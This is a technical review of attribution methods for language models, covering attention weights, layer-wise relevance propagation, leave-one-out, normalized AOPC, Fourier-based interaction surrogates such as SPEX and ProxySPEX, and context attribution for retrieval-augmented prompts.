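Many papers had presented attention weights as evidence of which words a model relied on. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this claim in *Attention is not Explanation* by comparing the weights with leave-one-out scores. Their main models were BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

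The average τ was about 0.33 on sentences from film reviews and 0.30 on whole reviews. It was lowest on posts about hockey and baseball, at 0.05 and 0.14 for the two classes, and did not exceed 0.44 on any dataset. Leave-one-out scores agreed better with gradients, by more than 0.2 on average.

The weak agreement was partly due to the BiLSTM. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a simple network that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average, agreement between attention and leave-one-out rose by about 0.375. This is probably because each position in the simple network holds information about only one word, whereas a BiLSTM mixes in information from the surrounding text, so attention to a position is not the same as reliance on the word there.

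Jain and Wallace also randomly shuffled the attention weights for one negative film review, which changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. This is stronger evidence against reading the weights as an explanation, because it doesn't depend on leave-one-out being the right standard.

In a reply later that year, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter set out conditions under which attention can be informative. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compared attention with the amount of information that a model's internal state at each position carries about its output. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.88 for three combinations of network and attention mechanism. However, the study averaged over a test set, comparing the position with the highest weight in each text, then the second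 highest, and so on, so it doesn't show the effect of deleting a particular word.

### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. also used leave-one-out as the reference, this time for a transformer. They focused on two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs only one forward and one backward pass. LRP distributes the model's output score backward, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. The shares add up to the output score, and in a purely linear network they equal the leave-one-out scores.

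CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ in how they handle attention. An attention head multiplies its weights by vectors called values, which carry information from each position. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP passes half to the values and half to the weights. It sends the weights' half back through the softmax, using a linear approximation, and divides it equally between the two sets of vectors that produced the weights.

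Equal splitting makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The leave-one-out scores are the same in both cases. You et al. found the same problem in two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, which shared their weights and computed the same function in different orders. The AttnLRP scores from the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

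For text, they used versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer model, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and whole reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. They removed one token at a time using the attention mask and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they calculated the Pearson correlation between these leave-one-out scores and another method's scores, then averaged the correlations over the dataset. They also compared LRP with integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers.

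In this table, a high LeRF value and a low MoRF value are good.

| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | LeRF | MoRF | LeRF − MoRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| SST: AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST: CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| SST: attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SST: integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
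| IMDB: leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
| IMDB: AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB: CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
| IMDB: attention rollout | 0.04 | 2.85 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| IMDB: integrated gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |

You et al. treat leave-one-out as the ground truth and conclude that the softmax step is a major source of error in AttnLRP, since CP-LRP skips that step and agrees better with leave-one-out on SST. This is reasonable if the aim is to approximate single deletions with less compute. But their deletion curves are evidence against using leave-one-out as the ground truth for importance in general. On SST, AttnLRP separates the two curves slightly better than leave-one-out does, even though its correlation with leave-one-out is only 0.22. On IMDB, both versions of LRP separate the curves about twice as well as leave-one-out does.

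A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that a method ranks words badly. Pearson correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores, while a deletion curve depends only on their order.

Leave-one-out has the best LeRF value of the five methods on SST, but its MoRF value is worse than that of either version of LRP. It was good at finding words the model could do without, but less good at finding the words whose joint removal did the most damage. The AND model above has the same pattern, so complementary words such as "not" and "good" could be responsible, but this is only a guess because You et al. did not measure interactions.

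The large gap on IMDB probably exaggerates the weakness of leave-one-out. To save computing time, You and colleagues built the IMDB curves by deleting blocks of 16 tokens, but calculated leave-one-out scores for single tokens. Deleting a block can remove redundant words together, even if each had a leave-one-out score near zero. Leave-one-out scores for whole blocks would have made a fairer comparison.

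They also applied the CP-LRP rule to some layers and the AttnLRP rule to the rest. On SST, using CP-LRP in layers 7 to 12 gave the highest correlation with leave-one-out, 0.55, but the gap between the curves was only 0.77. Using it in every layer except the first gave the widest gap, 0.98, with a correlation of 0.52. That combination also had a slightly better LeRF value than leave-one-out, 1.12 against 1.11.

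On IMDB, changing the rule in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but widened the gap from 6.36 to 6.67. This is a clear exception to the claim by You et al. that the gains in middle and later layers are consistent across both measures. A researcher who selected methods by their agreement with leave-one-out would have rejected this change, even though it improved the deletion curves.

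The text results come from one architecture and two sentiment datasets, and the study used only one way of removing words. The table has no error bars, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.78 on SST may be noise. The study also didn't test models that generate text.

### Comparing deletion curves across models

These comparisons are between methods on the same model. Some researchers also compare AOPC values between models, for instance to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that do this. They argue that these studies' conclusions may be wrong because the best and worst possible AOPC values differ between models.

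The correct ranking of words can have different comprehensiveness in two models, even if both are additive. Suppose four words contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the score in one model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in another, so the full score is 1 in both. The correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second, because the second relies on fewer words.

Interactions between words shift the highest and lowest possible scores further. Across all possible rankings, AOPC ranges from 0.65 to 0.925 in the AND model and from 0.325 to 0.6 in the OR model. The worst ranking for the AND model therefore has higher comprehensiveness than the best ranking for the OR model.

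Normalized AOPC corrects for this by placing each value between the limits for the same model and text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

(The equation printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lower one, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.)

The exact method finds the best and worst deletion orders by trying every order. Edin and colleagues say this takes n! runs of the model, about 479 million for 12 words, and they used it only on texts of up to 12 words. Far fewer runs could be enough, because the score after a deletion depends on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were deleted. A researcher could score all 4,096 subsets of 12 words once and work out the best and worst orders from those scores.

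For longer texts, beam search can approximate the limits. It begins by deleting each word alone and keeps the B deletions with the largest drops. It then extends each of these with every remaining word, adds the new drop to the running total and keeps the B orders with the largest totals, repeating this until no words are left. A second search keeps the smallest totals to approximate the lower limit. Compute grows with B × n² for a text of n words, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes with BERT and B = 5.

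With a beam size of 1, the search for the upper limit is the same as remeasuring leave-one-out scores after each deletion. A beam size of 5 was enough on four of the five datasets, but the news articles required 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in those articles affect the prediction only when several are deleted together, though they did not test this.

The tests covered twelve language models, each fine-tuned to classify sentiment, news topics or logical relations between sentences. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the upper limit on AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A raw AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

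Normalizing changed some comparisons between models. Two news classifiers had the same raw comprehensiveness, 0.58, under DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through the whole transformer. After normalization, their values were 0.85 and 0.95. On the news articles, the rank correlation between the models' raw and normalized comprehensiveness was only 0.25. On the other datasets, it was between 0.71 and 0.93, so most pairs of models kept their order. Sufficiency rankings changed more on the sentiment datasets, where the correlations were between 0.43 and 0.72.

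Some differences between models remained after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as the assumption that words act independently, fit the RoBERTa model less well.

The order of explanation methods within a model changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Normalization cannot change this order on a single text, because every method has the same two limits. It can change the order when scores are averaged over many texts, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range between their limits. Edin and colleagues therefore consider raw AOPC adequate for ranking methods on one model, but recommend normalizing before comparing models, even models that differ only in their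 random training seed.

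## Deleting random subsets and fitting the interactions

To test groups of features beyond those on one deletion curve, researchers delete many random groups and fit a simple function, called a surrogate, to the recorded scores. The surrogate predicts the score for any group, so researchers can measure its error by deleting new groups and comparing the actual scores with its predictions.

### From random masks to a surrogate

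The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each feature to decide whether it stays. The resulting pattern is a mask.
2. Apply the mask, run the model and record the score. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of masks.
3. Fit a surrogate to the masks and their scores.
4. Predict the scores for new masks and compare them with the model's actual scores.

The simplest surrogate is additive, with a baseline and one weight per feature. Researchers often fit it with the LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large weights and so sets many to zero. Other surrogates also have weights for pairs or larger sets of features.

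A common measure of accuracy on the new masks is held-out R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the surrogate) / (squared error of always predicting the mean score)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative value means it does worse.

*ContextCite* (2024) evaluates scores for parts of a prompt with the linear datamodeling score, which depends only on whether the predicted effects of removing different groups of parts are in the right order. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the scores in it. The metric is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual effects over many random groups. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this metric alongside the top-k drop, which is the drop from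 removing the k highest-ranked features together.

We can also apply this test to leave-one-out scores, but a high rank correlation doesn't prove that the scores for several features sum to the drop from removing them together. Take the three interchangeable features from earlier, where the score is 3, 4 and 6 with one, two and three present, and suppose it is 0 with none. Each feature has a leave-one-out score of 2, so the predicted drops for removing one, two or three are 2, 4 and 6. The actual drops are 2, 3 and 6. Both sets of drops have the same order, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the features interact.

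Both metrics also depend on which masks the researcher draws. In a 300-word review, coin tosses nearly always keep between 125 and 175 words and almost never delete just one. Held-out R² on such masks therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on half-deleted texts. A surrogate can do well on those and still be wrong about a single deletion from the intact text. It can also miss strong redundancy, because if a prompt contains ten copies of a fact, coin tosses remove all ten in only about one in 1,024 masks.

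### How much single-feature weights can carry

Even with unlimited masks, an additive surrogate can only fit part of a response that contains interactions. The Fourier transform gives the exact limit. Like the Möbius terms, Fourier coefficients write the score as a sum over sets of features:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) × F(T), over all sets T

The coefficient F(T) has a plus sign if an even number of T's members are present and a minus sign if the number is odd. F(∅) is the average score over all masks. Under coin-toss masks, the terms are uncorrelated and each adds F(T)² to the variance of the score. The best possible additive surrogate therefore has

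R² = (Σ F(T)² over single features) / (Σ F(T)² over all non-empty sets)

This ceiling is 2/3 for two features joined by an OR or an AND, 3/7 for three sentences that state the same fact, and about 1% for ten such sentences.

The weights of the best additive surrogate are the Banzhaf values, so a LASSO weight approximates a Banzhaf value and not a leave-one-out score.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measured R² on 10,000 random masks per input for three tasks. In Sentiment, the small classifier DistilBERT labels film reviews as positive or negative. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For DROP and HotpotQA, the model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the score measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer.

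| Task and input length | Single features | With pairs | With triples | SPEX | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | – | 0.76 | −6.77 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | 0.58 | −0.07 |
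| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | – | 0.48 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The single-feature column comes from a regression that estimates Banzhaf values. The next two columns add every pair and then every triple, which became too slow for longer inputs. SPEX, the paper's own method, adds only a small number of interactions.

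The shortest HotpotQA prompts are the clearest evidence against additivity. The researchers used at least 16,128 masks per prompt, which is more than the number of possible subsets of 13 or fewer sentences. The value of 0.38 is therefore probably close to the best that single-sentence weights can achieve. Adding pairs raises it by 0.25 and adding triples raises it by another 0.14, as one would expect when an answer depends on combining several facts. Film reviews are closer to additive, though single-word weights still leave about 40% of the variance unexplained in the longest ones.

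SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, predicts worse than the mean on most rows. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the full score, not to predict the scores of half-deleted inputs. That explains a low R², but an R² of −17.31 means a squared error about 18 times that of the mean. Estimation noise probably contributes, since SHAP has to estimate over a thousand values for the longest reviews. A Shapley-Taylor surrogate with triples had an R² of −710.85 on reviews of only 16 to 31 words.

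These results do not directly measure how well leave-one-out scores predict group deletions, because the study did not include leave-one-out as a baseline. Its baselines were LIME (a sparse linear fit that gives more weight to lightly masked inputs), SHAP, Banzhaf values and three interaction indices.

### Finding interactions without listing them

With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. Most interaction methods list every set up to a chosen size, which is why the table has gaps. SPEX avoids listing them by assuming that few Fourier coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small sets (low degree). It then chooses masks that allow the large coefficients to be decoded from the scores, much as a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal.

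For inputs of 93 to 215 features, the method works as follows:

1. Draw eight random patterns of features and combine them in all 256 possible ways. A feature stays in a mask if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen patterns.
2. Score the 256 masks and take their Fourier transform. The result is 256 sums, each of which mixes the coefficients of many sets. If 100 coefficients are large, about two-thirds of them will be the only large one in their sum.
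3. Score the same masks 40 more times, each time flipping a fixed group of features, so that those present are removed and those removed come back. A flip reverses the sign of F(T) if it involves an odd number of T's members.
4. Treat the 40 signs as a message in an error-correcting code and decode it to find the members of T. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can corrupt some signs, but the code tolerates a few errors.
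5. Repeat the whole design with two more draws of random patterns. Whenever the decoder finds a coefficient, subtract it from every sum that contains it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own.

This takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs of the model, compared with at most 216 for leave-one-out. In the basic decoder, the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in T can be at most five, so it cannot find interactions among more than five features. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier transform because small errors in the scores remain small in its coefficients. Möbius terms add and subtract many scores, which can amplify the errors, and an earlier algorithm based on them failed for this reason.

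On a conference poster, Kang and colleagues show a surrogate for the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". It has negative weights for "never" (−0.45) and "fails" (−0.61), but positive weights for the pair (0.70) and for "never", "fails" and "impress" together (0.97). Methods that give each word only one score marked both "never" and "fails" as positive, probably because that score combines the word's own effect with its interactions.

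The method also helps with debugging. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the trolley problem without a dilemma correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 trials, about as rarely as GPT-4o mini, but different words lowered its accuracy. Many words in the last sentence, about the strain of pulling a lever before stretching, individually had negative weights, and "you haven't yet" formed a strong three-way interaction. Deleting the whole sentence confirmed that it did harm, even though it gives a reason for the correct answer. Accuracy rose, but only to 20.8%.

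### Trees, hierarchy and ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They observed that when a set of features has a large interaction, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" interact as a triple, the pairs and single words within it are likely to have large coefficients. A search can therefore start with the features that have large effects and extend only those. There are 161,700 possible triples among 100 features, but only 120 among ten features with large effects.

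Butler and colleagues measured this hierarchy with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest Fourier coefficients, they removed each feature in turn from the coefficient's set and calculated the fraction of the resulting sets that were also in the top k. The direct subset rate is the average of these fractions. For example, if the top four sets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three each have a rate of 1, and {1, 3} has a rate of 1/2 because {1} is in the list but {3} is not. The average is 7/8.

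The rate was consistently above 80% on film reviews and on a task that matches images with captions. It is high partly because removing the only member of a single-feature set leaves the empty set, which is usually in the list because its coefficient, the average score, is large. If 60% of the top sets were single features, the overall rate would be 80% even if only half the subsets of the larger sets were in the list. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be present, also supported hierarchy but declined as k grew.

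Leave-one-out can miss features even when their interactions are hierarchical in this sense. In an OR of three sentences, every non-empty set has a Fourier coefficient of the same size, so the hierarchy is perfect, but every leave-one-out score is zero. Random deletion detects each sentence's effect because it often removes the other two.

ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees to scores from coin-toss masks. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, for example on whether "never" is present and then, depending on the result, on whether "fails" is present. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The fitting algorithm chooses each split for the immediate improvement in fit, so it easily finds interactions that build on smaller effects.

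Butler and colleagues then convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, working upward from the leaves. At each node that tests whether a feature is present, they average the "absent" and "present" branches' coefficients for each set of features. They also take half the difference, absent minus present, and assign it to that set with the tested feature added.

For the OR of a and b, the tree first splits on a. If a is present, the score is 1. If a is absent, the tree splits on b, which gives coefficients of 0.5 for the empty set and −0.5 for {b}. Combining the two branches gives 0.75 for the empty set and −0.25 for each of {a}, {b} and {a, b}. The three non-empty sets contribute equally to the variance, and an additive model can capture only the contributions of {a} and {b}, so the additive ceiling for an OR is 2/3.

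ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the recorded scores if cross-validation shows an improvement. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on both film reviews and image captions.

The method performs poorly when interactions aren't hierarchical. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random five-feature interactions and no coefficients for smaller sets. Splitting the data on a single feature doesn't improve the fit to such a function, so the trees have no basis for choosing a first split. SPEX doesn't need hierarchy, although it still needs sparsity.

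### How much the interactions improve prediction

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with an additive LASSO on four datasets. For an input with n features, they used α × n × log₂(n) masks, with α set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured R² on 1,000 new masks per input.

| Dataset | Features per input | Masks per input at α = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 256–512 words | 16,384–36,864 |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 16,384–36,864 |
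| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 3,072–7,168 |
| MS-COCO (images with captions) | 60–85 image patches and words | About 2,800–4,400 |

The experiments used DistilBERT to classify the reviews and CLIP, which relates images to text, for MS-COCO. The paper's main text lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but its appendix lists the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both.

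ProxySPEX predicted the scores about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO on average. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the LASSO had stopped, as expected if the LASSO had reached the limit of what an additive model can predict. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger numbers of masks.

These percentages appear to be relative gains, which can look large when R² is low. On HotpotQA, R² reached only about 0.3, so even the better surrogate missed more than two-thirds of the variance. Kang and colleagues had reported 0.53 for single-sentence weights and 0.63 for SPEX on prompts of similar length. A shortage of masks probably doesn't explain the LASSO's lower result, since several thousand masks are plenty for about a hundred weights. The two studies may have used different models. The main text also describes the score as perplexity, a measure of how unexpected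 the original answer is, while the appendix describes it as the logarithm of perplexity. Taking the logarithm can create or remove interactions.

A second test examined deletions close to the intact input. For each r from 3 to 7, the researchers used each surrogate to select the r features whose joint removal was predicted to change the score most, then removed them. With the LASSO, these are the features with the largest weights. With ProxySPEX, an optimisation program searches for the best group, taking interactions into account.

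According to Butler and colleagues, the features that ProxySPEX chose influenced the output over 20% more than those chosen by additive methods. SPEX beat the LASSO only on Sentiment, because it had too few masks on the other datasets. This test is more relevant to measuring joint deletion than R² on half-deleted inputs. However, it rewards any change in the score, including one that makes the original answer more likely.

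A method can find a clearly more influential group of features than other methods do, even if removing that group has little effect. In the earlier study by Kang and colleagues, removing 3 to 7 words from short reviews changed the score by an amount roughly equal to the score itself, enough to reverse some classifications. On HotpotQA, removing 3 to 7 sentences changed the score by less than 1%.

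This study also omitted leave-one-out as a baseline. For an input with 100 features, leave-one-out needs 101 runs, while ProxySPEX at α = 8 needs about 5,300. The comparison with the LASSO shows that modelling interactions helps, but not how much of that advantage remains over leave-one-out.

### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They studied the first three layers, the middle three (14–16) and the last three separately. Each group has 96 heads.

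For each group, the researchers set the outputs of 5,000 random subsets of heads to zero and recorded accuracy on 120 of the questions. They scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in each layer to compensate. ProxySPEX and the LASSO each fitted a surrogate to the results and chose which heads to keep. The researchers also tested a simpler method that picks the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size.

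The left half of this table shows how much of the ProxySPEX surrogate's variance comes from single heads and how much comes from interactions. The right half shows ProxySPEX's reported accuracy advantage on the 111 remaining questions, by share of heads kept.

| Layers | Single heads | Within one layer | Across layers | 50% kept | 66% kept | 83% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% | +11% | +2% | +4% |
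| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% | +6% | +1% | +5% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% | +1% | +3% | +3% |

ProxySPEX had the highest accuracy at every level, and the accuracies were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. Most of its advantages were small. One test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so an advantage of 1% to 3% is only a few questions. In their later overview, Butler and colleagues add that pruning in this way can even improve task performance.

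An additive surrogate could reproduce 80% of the variation that ProxySPEX captured in the first three layers, but only 51% in the last three. Almost all the growth in the remainder comes from interactions between heads in the same layer, whose share rises from 8% to 39%. Part of that share may come from the scaling step, because removing one head increases the output of every other head in its layer. But this happens at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the rise.

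When half the heads remain, the pruning advantage is 11% in the most additive group and 1% in the least additive, where interactions are strongest. An additive ranking can still order heads correctly despite a large share of interactions. The experiment cannot detect backups outside the three layers under study, because heads in other layers stay on throughout.

### Which words interact

SPEX and ProxySPEX search for interactions in one input at a time. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) looked instead for patterns across many Wikipedia sentences. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the preceding text, and BERT, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They removed tokens by replacing them with a padding token.

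For each pair, they recorded the model's output with both tokens present, with each one missing and with both missing, then calculated

‖v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without i and j)‖ / ‖v(N)‖

Here v is a list of probabilities for all possible tokens, and the vertical bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Singhvi and colleagues call this a Shapley-Taylor index, but it doesn't average over other sets of tokens. It is the pairwise interaction at the full input, I(i, j), except for the division and the use of many probabilities at once. Because a length is never negative, the index cannot distinguish redundancy from complementarity.

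Interactions weakened steadily as the two tokens moved further apart and as the pair moved further from the token being predicted. They were much stronger in GPT-2 than in BERT at short distances. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat distant context more like an unordered bag of words. The measure doesn't fully support this, because distant words may have less effect of any kind. Dividing the interaction by the two single-token drops would show whether distant words combine more additively.

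Singhvi and colleagues also counted the grammatical links between two words and compared pairs at the same distance in the text. Wherever the correlation was statistically significant, words with fewer links between them interacted more strongly. The relationship was stronger in BERT, particularly for words far apart in the text.

Idioms such as "break a leg" are a good test case for interactions, because their meaning isn't the sum of their words' meanings. In BERT, two tokens from the same multiword expression interacted more than an average pair at every distance, especially when the model was predicting a nearby token. In GPT-2, they did so only when they were further apart and further from the prediction. At short range, other factors seem to affect the interaction more than the idiom does.

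By contrast, pieces of a single word interacted less than neighbouring tokens did on average in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. This held in English, German and Turkish. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the model can infer a missing piece from the rest of the word, so removing it takes away little information.

### Cost and readability

ProxySPEX still needed 5,000 runs for each group of attention heads, which took about two and a half hours on one high-end GPU. At the same speed, leave-one-out scores for the 96 heads would take under three minutes.

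Two papers from 2026 reduce different parts of the computation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduces ProxySHAP, which fits boosted trees, as ProxySPEX does, but calculates the desired interaction index directly from them. ProxySPEX first extracts Fourier coefficients from the trees and discards the small ones. Keeping more coefficients brings its results closer to those of ProxySHAP but makes converting them to the index much slower. ProxySHAP saves computation after the language model has run, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs.

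Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the number of evaluations needed for leave-one-out. They model removing a token as gradually reducing attention to it, and write the score as a Taylor series around the intact prompt. One gradient gives the linear terms for all tokens, and they estimate the remaining terms from derivatives in random directions. Interactions between tokens add noise to these estimates. If the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough (a condition called stability), the number of evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They prove that no method with access to the same derivatives can do fundamentally better.

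Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run because it includes derivatives, and the experiments cover only a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B. The method reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out on long prompts, but it estimates only single deletions, so it does not improve predictions of joint deletion.

A list of 200 signed coefficients is also hard to read. To find the drop from deleting a set of features, a reader has to compare the surrogate's predictions with and without them, because the set's Fourier coefficient doesn't equal that drop. Kang and colleagues checked their interactions against human judgement on HotpotQA, where annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX matched these annotations better than the other interaction methods, but the annotators had marked at most about 30% of the sentences in its top ten interactions.

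Annotators mark what a person needs, not what the model used, so low overlap doesn't prove that the interactions are wrong. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises another problem with the comparison, which is that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns combinations. An annotator who marks two sentences doesn't record whether the answer needs both or only one.

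## Removing passages from a prompt

Many prompts include documents for the model to use. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component adds documents related to the user's question to the prompt before the language model answers. Context attribution means working out which of these documents, or which sentences in them, produced the answer. Redundancy is a common problem because a report may show a number in a chart and repeat it in the text and summary, and a search often returns several documents that state the same fact.

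### Scoring a fixed answer

Researchers usually keep the model's original answer fixed and measure how probable it is when part of the prompt is removed. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) calculates leave-one-out scores this way, using the answer's log-probability. Its features, called sources, can be sentences, paragraphs or documents.

The alternative is to let the model write a new answer after each deletion and have another model grade it, but the grades can be erratic. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reports a case in which two answers that meant the same thing to a human reader received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

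Adding sources to a prompt increases both the number of runs and the compute each run takes, so the compute for exact leave-one-out scores grows roughly with the square of the number of sources. AttriBoT combines several ways of reducing this compute.

The simplest way to reduce the computation is caching. A model that processes text from left to right computes vectors for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If sentence 40 is deleted, the vectors for the first 39 sentences stay the same, so the model can reuse them. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the runs about 1.6 times faster in practice. The scores change only by rounding error.

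A smaller model from the same family can also score the sources in place of the large one, by calculating how probable the large model's answer is with each source missing. On questions from HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. A more cautious version uses the small model only to discard unpromising sources, then has the large model score the rest.

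Hierarchical scoring reduces the number of runs. For a document of ten paragraphs, a researcher might delete each paragraph in turn and join the two whose deletion lowers the score most into a shorter prompt, then delete one sentence at a time from that prompt.

Together, these methods can make attribution more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. To check accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a statistical test to pick out the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores, then measured how highly each approximation ranked them. Across three question-answering datasets, AttriBoT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and compute than attention weights, gradients and the other baselines. This evaluation treats leave-one-out as the correct answer, so an approximation that reproduces leave-one-out's mistakes is still scored as accurate.

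### When a paragraph's drop hides its sentences

Hierarchical scoring assumes that a paragraph's drop is close to the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

That can be consistent with the surrogate results for HotpotQA, where single-sentence weights explained only about half the variance or less. Those surrogates had to predict scores for half-deleted prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues removed one paragraph from an otherwise complete prompt. Many of the interactions in HotpotQA are also probably between paragraphs from different articles rather than within a paragraph. Still, a correlation of 0.97 doesn't rule out exceptions, because a few paragraphs with very large drops can dominate it.

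The table shows cases where the assumption matters. Suppose a fact raises the log-probability of the answer by 3, and repeating the fact adds nothing.

| Prompt | Paragraph drop | Exact sentence scores | Result of hierarchical scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One paragraph states the fact once | 3 | 3 | Finds the sentence |
| One paragraph states the fact twice | 3 | 0 and 0 | Keeps the paragraph, but both sentences score 0 |
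| Two paragraphs each state the fact once | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Is likely to discard both paragraphs |
| One paragraph contains the fact and a sentence that lowers the score by 3 | 0 | 3 and −3 | Is likely to discard the sentence with the highest exact score |

In the second and third cases, hierarchical scoring misses important sentences that exact leave-one-out would also miss. The last case is an approximation error, even though the sentences don't interact and their scores add exactly. A paragraph's drop reliably points to its important sentences only if their effects don't cancel and no other paragraph can replace them.

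Discarding paragraphs can also change the scores of the sentences that remain. If two paragraphs state the same fact and the first stage keeps only one, the score of the remaining copy rises from 0 to 3, as the score of b did in the earlier example once a was removed. This score differs from the exact leave-one-out score but is arguably more useful. But if an answer requires facts from three paragraphs and the researcher keeps only two, the shortened prompt no longer supports the answer, so the remaining sentences may score close to zero.

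### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in two benchmarks for question answering over long documents with charts and tables. They counted a passage as a strict copy if it established the same fact on its own, with the same value, but the benchmark did not list it as correct evidence. For example, one question is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the text on that page also gives the percentage, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34.

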